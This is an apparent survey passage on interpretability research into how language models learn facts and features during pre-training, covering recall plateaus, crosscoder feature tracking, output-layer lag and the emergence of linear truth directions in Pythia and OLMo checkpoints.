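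Zucchet and colleagues created a population of fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", with the sentences in random order. Each attribute had 25 possible wordings. For each person, they used 20 of these in training and kept five for testing, so memorizing whole sentences would not help on the test.

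The name and the type of attribute always come before the answer, so the loss on the answer's tokens, called the attribute loss, measures recall. The baseline for comparison is the loss of an ideal model that predicts answers only from how common each one is, with no information about individuals. For degree subjects, with 100 equally common options, that loss is ln 100, or about 4.6. Any lower loss requires some information about particular people.

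A transformer with 44 million parameters learned in three phases. Its loss quickly fell to the lowest level possible without knowledge of specific people, stayed there for a long time, and then the model began to learn who had which attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This fits a statistical explanation, in which a model has to process several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person. Doubling the number of people halves how often each person's biographies appear, so the plateau lasts longer. The same three phases appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network, which has no attention.

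### Recall circuits that form during the plateau

Earlier research on trained transformers suggests that they recall such facts in three steps.

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token.
2. The MLPs at that position use the full name to look up information stored in their weights, and add it to the residual stream.
3. A late attention layer copies the requested attribute to the position where the model has to give the answer.

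Zucchet and colleagues argue that the last step also matters for learning, because gradients flow back along the same routes that information takes forward. Until the model attends from the answer to the name, the error signal spreads over many irrelevant tokens, and little of it reaches the MLPs at the name, where the facts would be stored. On this account, the attention circuit has to form before the MLPs can learn the facts, and the plateau is the period when it forms.

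They tested this with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints along the way. Then they trained a new model from the same starting weights and on the same data, but replaced its attention patterns at every layer with those a saved checkpoint produced. The rest of the new model learned as usual. If the model spends the plateau building attention patterns, patterns from later in the plateau should make learning faster.

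They did, and the new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the reference model attended little to names and more to the words that show which attribute comes next. This is enough to learn how common each answer is.

This experiment is causal evidence that the attention patterns formed during the plateau speed up the learning of facts. Like the clamping experiments on induction heads, it supplies part of the mechanism and measures how fast the rest develops. Because it replaces the patterns of all heads at once, it cannot show that the copying step in particular was missing. For evidence of that, Zucchet and colleagues measured attention from the answer's position to the name, which rose throughout the plateau, but they describe this analysis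 as "purely correlational". Attention that gathers the parts of a name appeared within a few hundred steps, so it does not explain the long delay.

Attention to names thus changes while the attribute loss is flat, as a progress measure should. But it tracks only how the model retrieves stored facts, not whether the facts are still intact. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so monitoring attention alone would have missed the collapse. They reproduced the collapse in a small MLP with no attention layers, which suggests that the new facts overwrote the old ones in the MLP weights.

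As soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training data, they also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in it.

### How uneven data shortens the plateau

If the attention circuit works for everyone once it has formed, a model could build it from a few people who appear often. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person appear with a probability proportional to

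i^(−α).

With α = 0, everyone appears equally often. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 700 times as often as they would with α = 0, and the rarest about a third as often.

Uneven data shortened the plateau, and α between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best regardless of population size. Higher values worked less well, probably because the models overfitted to the most common people. Uneven data also has a drawback after the plateau, because the models take longest to learn the rarest people. The best distribution for final recall therefore depends on how much of the training the plateau would otherwise take up.

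Zucchet and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by training first on a subset of the people, then on everyone equally often. This schedule gave better final recall than any fixed value of α they tried, especially with large populations. These experiments show that the mix of training data can affect when recall appears, so a forecast based only on the number of training steps would fail if the mix changed. The experiments don't isolate the circuit's role, because changing the frequencies also changes what else the model learns from the data.

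### Finding a fact by its order of mention

A model can also use facts that it has never learned but that appear in its prompt. Suppose the prompt states "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then asks what Bob eats. The model could find the right sentence by Bob's name or by its place in the list. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, proposes that models mostly use the place. In this account, the activation vector at the end of the question is approximately

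h = c + a_p,

where c depends on the prompt and a_p is a "fact address" shared by all prompts, which depends only on whether the relevant fact came first, second and so on.

Reversing the two sentences tests this. Changing the question from Alice to Bob moves the vector by a_2 − a_1 in the original order and by a_1 − a_2 in the reversed order, so the two changes should have a cosine of −1. If the vector represented the person instead, the change would be the same in both orders, giving a cosine of 1.

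Zhou also estimated the four addresses from lists of four facts, and measured how much of the variation between questions these addresses explained on new lists (R²). Zhou then steered the model by adding a difference such as a_2 − a_1 to the vector after a question about the first fact, and counted how often the model gave the second fact's content. The results for ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B included the following.

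| Training tokens | Correct answers without steering | Cosine after reversal | R² (best layer) | Steering succeeds | Random direction "succeeds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 billion | 24.9% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| 42 billion | 50.0% | −0.61 | 0.52 | 25.1% | 14.6% |
| 210 billion | 67.4% | −0.74 | 0.74 | 50.1% | 9.3% |
| 3.9 trillion | 89.2% | −0.59 | 0.66 | 14.6% | 2.5% |
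| Released model | 92.4% | −0.78 | 0.71 | 33.1% | 1.8% |

At 17 billion tokens, the model gave the right content about as often as it would have by guessing among the four. It had apparently learned to name an item from the list, but not which one. The network that Singh and colleagues trained similarly began by learning only that the answer was one of two labels. Yet the addresses already explained 29% of the variation between questions at that point.

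Steering at this checkpoint worked no better than adding a random direction. Even adding the model's own change for the intended question succeeded only 16.7% of the time, so the failure does not show that the addresses were wrong. At the layer where Zhou intervened, the rest of the model did not yet use this information to choose an answer. The geometry formed first, and by 42 billion tokens it influenced the answer.

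The lead time is very uncertain. R² rose above zero between 5 and 17 billion tokens, and accuracy rose above guessing between 17 and 42 billion, so the lead could be anything up to 37 billion tokens. The order was also observed in only one training run. Steering shows that the later checkpoints use the addresses, but nobody has blocked or supplied them during training to see whether the skill develops later or sooner.

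The later checkpoints also show that monitoring only one layer can give a misleading picture of a skill. Between 210 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens, steering at layer 16 became much less effective even though accuracy rose from 67% to 89%, because the layers at which the addresses work had shifted during training.

### Whether a fact appears for every task at once

Zucchet and colleagues tested recall in only one format, sentence completion. If a model can use a fact in some formats before others, when it "learns" the fact depends on the test. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) examined this by testing 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B on 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

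Their reasoning is that if a model stores each fact once for all purposes, a fact that it can retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it has mastered. If E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t, then

E(f, t) ≤ max(first checkpoint at which f appears in any other format, first checkpoint at which the model is competent at t).

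For example, suppose the model can first answer an open question about the capital of France at checkpoint 20, and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 30. The prediction is that it will choose Paris in a multiple-choice question by checkpoint 30. If it does so only at checkpoint 45, the prediction fails.

The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it, and in 50.3% for a 32B model. In the final 7B model, 23% of the variation in scores came from particular facts being easier or harder in particular formats, beyond the general difficulty of each fact and each format.

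A low bar for competence could explain part of this. A model counted as competent at a format once it retrieved a quarter of the facts in that format. Even if the model stores each fact only once, it might fail to retrieve many of the remaining facts at that point because it still handles the format poorly.

Ablations in finished models provide separate evidence. Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needs to recall one kind of fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing the set found for one format lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on official languages in other formats, and on other kinds of facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The search explicitly rewarded this selectivity, and some of the components may retrieve the fact for a particular format instead of storing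 it. Still, a model that can't recall a fact in one format after an ablation may be able to recall it in another.

The order of formats within training was only observed, but it was not random. Facts that a model first learned to produce, for example by filling in a blank, generally became available in other formats too, while facts that it first learned to recognise, for example in multiple-choice questions, often did not. An internal signal that appears when a model can recognise a fact could therefore seem to predict open recall long in advance, even if it doesn't predict that the model is about to learn the fact.

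## Interpretable features tracked across pre-training

Researchers who studied copying, grammar and factual recall each started from a structure they already had in mind. Sparse dictionaries allow a broader search, because researchers can fit one to a model's activations without naming any concept in advance, then look at what each of its thousands of entries responds to. A dictionary fitted to many checkpoints at once can show when a large number of features form. But the dictionary is itself a trained model, so part of a feature's apparent history can come from how researchers fitted the dictionary.

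### One shared code and a decoder for each checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list. Each direction on the list is a candidate feature. The list usually has more directions than the vector has dimensions, because models seem to fit in extra features by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

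Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint raises the correspondence problem, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no inherent link to feature 500 in the next. Even dictionaries that differ only in their random seeds learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids having to match features by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. Researchers first used crosscoders to follow features across a model's layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to follow features through training.

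Let h_t(x) be the activation vector for a token x at checkpoint t. The encoder combines the vectors from all checkpoints:

f(x) = σ( Σ_t E_t·h_t(x) + b ),

where each E_t is a matrix of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ sets weak values to zero. The result has one number f_i(x) for each feature, and every checkpoint shares it. The reconstruction at checkpoint t is

ĥ_t(x) = Σ_i f_i(x)·d_(i,t) + c_t,

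where d_(i,t) is the decoder vector of feature i at that checkpoint and c_t is another constant. Training minimises

loss = Σ_t ‖h_t(x) − ĥ_t(x)‖² + λ·Σ_t Σ_i Ω( f_i(x)·‖d_(i,t)‖ ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features, because Ω grows with the size of a feature's contribution. If a concept is missing from the activations at some checkpoint, a long decoder vector for that checkpoint increases both terms, so training shrinks it. The decoder norm ‖d_(i,t)‖ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint t.

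Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a feature for plural nouns has f = 2 on the word "teachers". Its decoder vectors might be as follows.

| Step | Decoder vector | Decoder norm | Size of contribution on "teachers" | Cosine with final vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1,000 | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.96 |
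| 143,000 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

This feature has begun to form by step 1,000, is close to full strength by step 10,000, and rotates as it grows. Only the shape of the norm curve is meaningful, because doubling every decoder vector and halving f leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, so researchers usually divide each curve by its maximum.

To check the decoder norm, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when each feature was active. Probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to read from the activations. But the labels came from the crosscoder, so this does not show that the model uses those features.

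The decoder norm is also a retrospective measure. The encoder uses activations from every checkpoint, including the last, so the features researchers follow through early training depend partly on how the model turned out. A crosscoder fitted halfway through a run might find different features.

The shared code also assumes that a feature responds to similar text throughout training. If a feature gradually becomes more selective, the crosscoder may split it into several. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long passages of repeated text, each present during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries produced more of these features, although each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one of them. The sudden switches from one feature to the next were therefore at least partly a product of the dictionary's size.

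Crosscoders can also merge features that should be separate. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, so using one entry across many checkpoints saves space. Ge and colleagues argue that unrelated features would not merge, because they are active on different text and merging them would make the reconstructions worse. This is convincing for unrelated features, but less so for related ones. For example, an early feature that detects the token "man" and a later one that detects singular nouns for people would often be active together.

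### When most features form

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. They used all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from later in training. At each checkpoint, the Pythia-160M crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active features. This makes it less likely that the crosscoder's shared features fail to describe early training.

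Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were already present in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, and peaked at different times afterward. Some grew gradually and others appeared abruptly. Most persisted once they had formed, with a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of checkpoints. This measure heavily weights early training, since 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of the run.

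The choice of checkpoints may also exaggerate the initialisation features. Eight of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 64 steps, when the weights have hardly changed, so the crosscoder has to reconstruct nearly the same random network several times. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the weights of Pythia-1B's output layer. It classed 24% of features as early and decaying, but only 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. Some features may really have vanished by then, but the proportion clearly depends on how many near-random checkpoints the researchers include.

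The training loss falls fastest before most features form, around step 1,000. Ge and colleagues propose that during this early period the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. They compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Both gaps closed rapidly early in training, and the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only those frequencies. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase.

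They also measured how much room each feature has in the activation space. At a given checkpoint, the dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i·d_j)²,

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. Two features at right angles in a two-dimensional space each have D = 1, for a total of 2. If they point the same way, each has D = 1/2 and the total is 1. Three features of equal length, 120 degrees apart, each have D = 2/3, so the total is again 2, although there are more features than dimensions.

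In both models, the total fell and then rose around the time the emergent features formed. In Pythia-160M, it reached about 70% of the number of dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features become compressed to make room for the new ones. The exact level means little because it depends on dictionary size, but the fall and rise appeared with dictionaries of different sizes.

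The case for two phases rests on timing, but other things change at about the same time, such as the end of Pythia's learning-rate warm-up at step 1,430. Pythia models also share their data and its order, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that other models go through the same phases at the same point in training.

### Directions that keep moving

According to Ge and colleagues, the decoder vectors of most emergent features turn sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotate more slowly, and their final directions still resemble those just after the turn.

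The sharp turn is hard to interpret because emergent features barely exist before step 1,000. A decoder vector close to zero has little effect on the reconstruction, so its direction may be mostly noise. The later similarity is more informative, but some of it could be left over from initialization, because each feature started crosscoder training with the same decoder vector at every checkpoint.

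Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, also found that directions keep moving, using a different method. They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint, used it to initialize an SAE for the second, and continued this way through the run. Later SAEs needed less than a twentieth of the usual training. Unlike a crosscoder, this method doesn't use later checkpoints, so researchers could apply it while a model is still training. Most of the results come from Pythia-410M, with further tests on models of 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

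Xu and colleagues found that feature directions drifted substantially even after the features had a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training. Starting each SAE from the previous one biases the method towards continuity, but they report control experiments in which this starting point did not fully explain the eventual stabilisation. The bias would also tend to hide drift, which makes the observed drift more credible.

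A feature can therefore form long before its direction settles, as the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied did. Researchers who date a feature by its similarity to the final direction may place its formation much too late.

This problem affects *The Birth of Knowledge*, in which Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained one SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints. They used the activation at the end of each of about 26,000 exam questions, and the SAE activated exactly one of its 512 features for each question. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and exceeded 99% by the end.

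Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the temporary fall could occur because features are reorganising or because training is less effective during that period. The curve shows when the final SAE can first detect the concepts in the activations, which could be well after the model first represents them. A low share may also mean only that the early activations are so similar that most questions activate the same few features.

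### Which kinds of feature come first

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to different tokens with a related meaning. To follow their formation, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint, and computed

M_i(t) = S_i(t) − S_random(t),

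where S_i(t) is the average cosine similarity between the activations for those 25 tokens at checkpoint t, and S_random(t) is the same average for unrelated tokens. If the two averages are 0.7 and 0.4, M is 0.3.

This measure started high for most token-level features, while for concept-level features it started lower and rose gradually before levelling off. Token-level features may start high without any learning, since even a random network gives each token its own starting vector, so copies of the same token have similar activations. The gradual rise for concept-level features is better evidence of learning. M does not depend on early dictionaries, but the 25 tokens come from the final dictionary, so the analysis would miss concepts that the model formed and later dropped.

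Ge and colleagues also found that features that peaked later in training tended to be more complex, though the relationship was weak. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1, for a single word or token, to 5, for a theme that links varied contexts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which a feature peaked, so the peak step accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings.

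In Pythia-6.9B, features identified by simple rules formed in a clearer order. Features that respond to the previous token formed at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens is about to repeat, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that stay active throughout a particular kind of context. Ge and colleagues note that this order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But the heads themselves form much earlier, at around step 410 by Aoyama and colleagues' formula. The late features may refine the original skill, or they may be parts of one concept that the crosscoder split up by time, as with the features for repeated passages.

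Sawmya and colleagues also report that features for physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the start, while those for history, biology and chemistry were inactive until about step 10,000. Given the problem with applying the final SAE to earlier checkpoints, this order could reflect when each feature's direction settled rather than when the model learned the subject.

### Linking features to performance

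A large decoder norm does not show that the model uses a feature, because much of the variation in a model's activations can have little effect on its predictions. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven language models into components at eight checkpoints each. They then looked for small sets of components that would preserve either the activations or the model's predictions. In the median model, preserving the activations took 73.0% of the components, but preserving the predictions took only 6.6%. The smaller set lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points while losing about 96% of the variance in the activations.

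These percentages depend on how heavily the search penalises each component it keeps. Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty for both purposes, although errors in activations and in predictions are measured in different units. Even so, the result suggests that crosscoders may devote many features to variation that hardly affects the output, because they learn to reconstruct activations.

To find features that do affect it, Ge and colleagues used attribution. In a subject–verb agreement task, the model might have to continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are". They compared each prompt x with a version x′ in which the number of the subject was switched, and scored the model by m, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. The attribution of feature i is

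[f_i(x) − f_i(x′)] · ∂m/∂f_i.

If a feature's value is 2 for "teachers" and 0 for "teacher", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of the feature, its attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This calculation treats the model as roughly linear, so the researchers averaged the slope over several points and then checked the highest-ranked features by ablation.

In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and where they end. The features that contributed most changed across checkpoints. For subject–verb agreement and copying, removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen largely restored it. Removing the top features also disrupted performance on identifying the recipient in sentences such as "John gave a drink to", but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it.

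These ablations show that performance at a given checkpoint depends on certain features, but not that the features can be used to predict it. Ge and colleagues ranked features by their average attribution over all checkpoints, which requires the whole run. They did not measure a lead time or block any feature during training.

### Features that gain and lose importance

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and compared how much each feature mattered at each checkpoint. They chose checkpoints where grammar accuracy or the similarity between activations changed. For Pythia-1B, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Subject–verb agreement accuracy on BLiMP rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then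 stayed stable.

Their measure starts from the indirect effect (IE) of a feature, which is the change in

log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

when the feature's activation becomes zero. A positive value means that the feature was helping. They estimated this effect with gradients and defined the relative indirect effect for checkpoints 1 and 2 as

RelIE_i = |IE_(i,2)| / ( |IE_(i,1)| + |IE_(i,2)| ).

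If removing a feature changes the score by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 at three checkpoints, their shares of the total are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same shares as one that helps equally at both.

The features in one Pythia-1B crosscoder included the following.

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
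|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical classes, and that its features continue to change after accuracy has levelled off. Most features with large effects were shared by the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others were specific to one of the two. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model they also studied, early features were often specific to one language, while later ones were more often shared by several. By the last checkpoint, the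 most important features for number agreement overlapped considerably among languages written in the Latin script, but less for Hindi and Arabic.

Three checkpoints are too few to trace a feature's history. A feature "specific" to 4 billion tokens could also have been important at 3 billion or 50 billion. The "man" feature seems to vanish and return, but another entry in the dictionary may have taken over its role at the middle checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that labelling features by hand is partly subjective. They trained crosscoders with three seeds, and all of them reconstructed the activations well, but that doesn't guarantee they learned the same features. The overall shift from tokens to classes is therefore more credible than the history of any one feature.

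Choosing checkpoints on either side of a rise in accuracy also makes it likely that some features will appear to form at the same time as the skill. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose between about steps 64 and 2,000, the same period in which Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form in two other Pythia models. Checkpoints chosen this way cannot show whether the features or the skill came first, or reveal cases where features form without a rise in accuracy.

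### The output layer also has to learn

Even if researchers date a feature correctly, the matching behaviour may appear later than the feature because the output layer, or readout, cannot yet use it. The readout also lagged in some of the grokking experiments. In a language model, the readout has a row of weights w_v for each token v, and the token's logit is h·w_v, where h is the final activation vector.

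Suppose h is (0, 1) after a plural subject and (0, −1) after a singular one. A linear probe can separate the two cases perfectly. But if the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), its dot product with h is 0 in both cases, and the model assigns the two verbs equal probability. If training changes that difference to (1, 1), the dot products become 1 and −1, and the model assigns the correct verb a higher probability in each case, although h has not changed.

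He and colleagues found such a gap in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model chose between verb forms no better than chance. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better when applied to the same activations. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance, so the first probe's accuracy did not come from the words alone.

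They dated changes in the readout with a crosscoder fitted to its rows. In all three Pythia models they studied, the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. Of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave this window and the other gave the adjacent one, so the date does not depend on a single dictionary. Measures that used no dictionary put the fastest change slightly earlier. In OLMo-2-7B, the strongest change came at a similar fraction of training, but it did not stand out clearly from chance.

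Most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked began to form around step 1,000, which falls within this window. The window also overlaps the period in which Pythia's induction heads probably form. Copying accuracy depends on the readout, but prefix-matching scores don't, because they are computed from attention weights. The readout could therefore explain part of a short delay between the two.

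To test whether the readout affects the timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The readout's features typically peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the rate. A slower readout also left a larger early gap between what a probe could decode and what the model's predictions expressed. The final losses were almost the same.

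Each of these models had only one training run. The output layer made up about 42% of their parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models. The experiment does show that changing how fast the output layer learns can change an apparent lead time.

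## The direction that separates true from false statements

Crosscoders can show when thousands of features form, but not why a model forms any particular one. In many language models, a linear probe can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, sometimes even on subjects outside the probe's training set. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes a full explanation of why next-token prediction would produce this direction, from a pattern in the training text to a vector in the activations. The paper develops the explanation in a very small network, then looks for the same sequence of events in Pythia.

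### Why a model might keep track of truth

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that in natural text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely than usual to appear later. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second. Unlike earlier "persona" theories, in which models learn to recognise truthful and untruthful kinds of author partly from their style, this version requires no difference in style.

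Ravfogel and colleagues drew evidence from MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled how certain each mentioned event is. They kept the 71,274 mentions labelled certain-true or certain-false, of which 2.09% were certain-false. If the labels were independent, two mentions from one article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, so when one mention is certain-false, the chance that another from the same article is also certain-false is 4.3%, compared with 2.1% overall.

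This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the labels describe events rather than statements. They follow FactBank, an earlier scheme in which "certain-false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened. "The minister did not resign" contains a certain-false event, but the sentence may well be true. An article may also mention the same certain-false event several times.

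### The value of one hidden bit

One study of the hypothesis avoids the complications of real text by using examples of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. "France Paris Spain Madrid" would be true. Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random. A single hidden bit, T, therefore determines whether the whole example is true.

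Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes, and there are A possible attributes, where A is large. If it ignores T, its best prediction for the second attribute gives the correct one a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. If it infers T from the first pair, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true examples and every attribute a probability of 1/A in false ones. The losses are as follows.

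| Example | Share of examples | Loss ignoring T | Loss using T | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | ρ | −log ρ | 0 | −log ρ |
| False | 1 − ρ | log A − log(1 − ρ) | log A | −log(1 − ρ) |

The average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ·log ρ − (1 − ρ)·log(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. In the second case, using T saves only 0.01 bits on each true example but 6.6 bits on each false one, so most of the benefit comes from the 1% of examples that are false.

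### How cancellation becomes a direction

The network that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically has one layer, no MLP, and an attention head that attends equally to every token so far. Each token z has an input vector e_z and an output vector u_z, all at right angles to one another. Leaving aside some terms for position, the trained attention weights W do the following to a subject x and an attribute y:

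W·e_x = −α₁·e_x + β₁·u_g(x)

W·e_y = α₂·e_s(y) − β₂·u_y

Here g(x) is the correct attribute of x, s(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. The subject contributes a positive term for its stored attribute and a negative term for itself, and the attribute contributes a positive term for its stored subject and a negative term for itself. After "France Paris", the two terms for France partly or wholly cancel, as do the two for Paris. After "France Rome", no terms cancel because the four are for France, Italy, Paris and Rome.

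The squared length of the sum of these terms is

(α₁ − α₂)² + (β₁ − β₂)² for a true pair, and

α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂² for a false pair.

The false pair's value is larger by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, so a true pair always gives a shorter vector.

A difference in length is not yet a linear direction. Because attention simply adds the contributions of the subject and the attribute, the activation vectors v satisfy

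v(France, Paris) + v(Italy, Rome) = v(France, Rome) + v(Italy, Paris).

Any linear score therefore has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false pairs, so no threshold can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

Normalisation, which divides the vector by its own length, removes this obstacle. Suppose all four coefficients are 2. Attention averages over two tokens, so it halves the terms above, leaving nothing for a true pair and four perpendicular parts of length 1 for a false one. The vector also contains the current token's own input vector and a marker for its position, each of length 1. The squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 6 for a false one. Normalisation therefore shrinks the position marker from length 1 to 1/√2, or 0.71, for the true pair and to 1/√6, or 0.41, for the false one. A probe that reads only the position marker can now distinguish true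 pairs from false ones, although a token's position is unrelated to truth.

The same step makes the next prediction more confident in true examples, because dividing by a smaller length gives larger logits. After "France Paris Spain", Madrid has the highest logit. After "France Rome Spain", Paris has not cancelled, so it ties with Madrid, and Madrid's logit is smaller than in the true example.

For a simplified version of this network, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps produce nearly this pattern of weights. The proof also covers ρ = 1, where every example is true and tracking T brings no benefit. In that network, the direction is a by-product of learning the facts. When they let the network learn its attention pattern too, no truth direction formed at ρ = 1, and the network learned to attend to the current token and ignore the earlier pair. The benefit from false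 examples may therefore matter when attention is learned, but Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory of why the direction still forms in that case when ρ is below 1.

### Facts first, truth later

The main experiments used a one-layer network in which every part was trained, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. During training, probes were fitted to distinguish true from false examples, using equal numbers of each. The results, averaged over five seeds, showed two phases of training.

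The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true examples, but was just as confident of the memorised attribute in false examples, where that prediction was usually wrong. The probes could not separate true from false examples until around batch 7,500 (about a million examples), when a linear separation appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident of the memorised attribute in false examples. Probes applied before normalisation did no better than always guessing the more common class, as the mechanism predicts.

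Memorisation came about 6,500 batches before the truth direction, but it would be a poor predictor of whether or when the direction appears, because values of ρ closer to 1 delayed the direction and at ρ = 1 it never appeared. The direction was also not a clear early sign of the change in confidence, because the two appeared together.

The same order of events appeared in transformers with MLPs and up to nine layers, trained on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. Each example joined two statements that were both true or both false. By the end of training, a probe on the final layer could separate the true pairs from the false ones almost perfectly. But each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiments don't show whether a single direction would come to cover many types, as truth directions do in large models.

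### A slower rise in Pythia

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on groups of four CounterFact statements, in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model's top prediction completed the fourth statement correctly, and how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements than after true ones (the entropy gap). They also trained a probe to detect whether the first three statements were true. The probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

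| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
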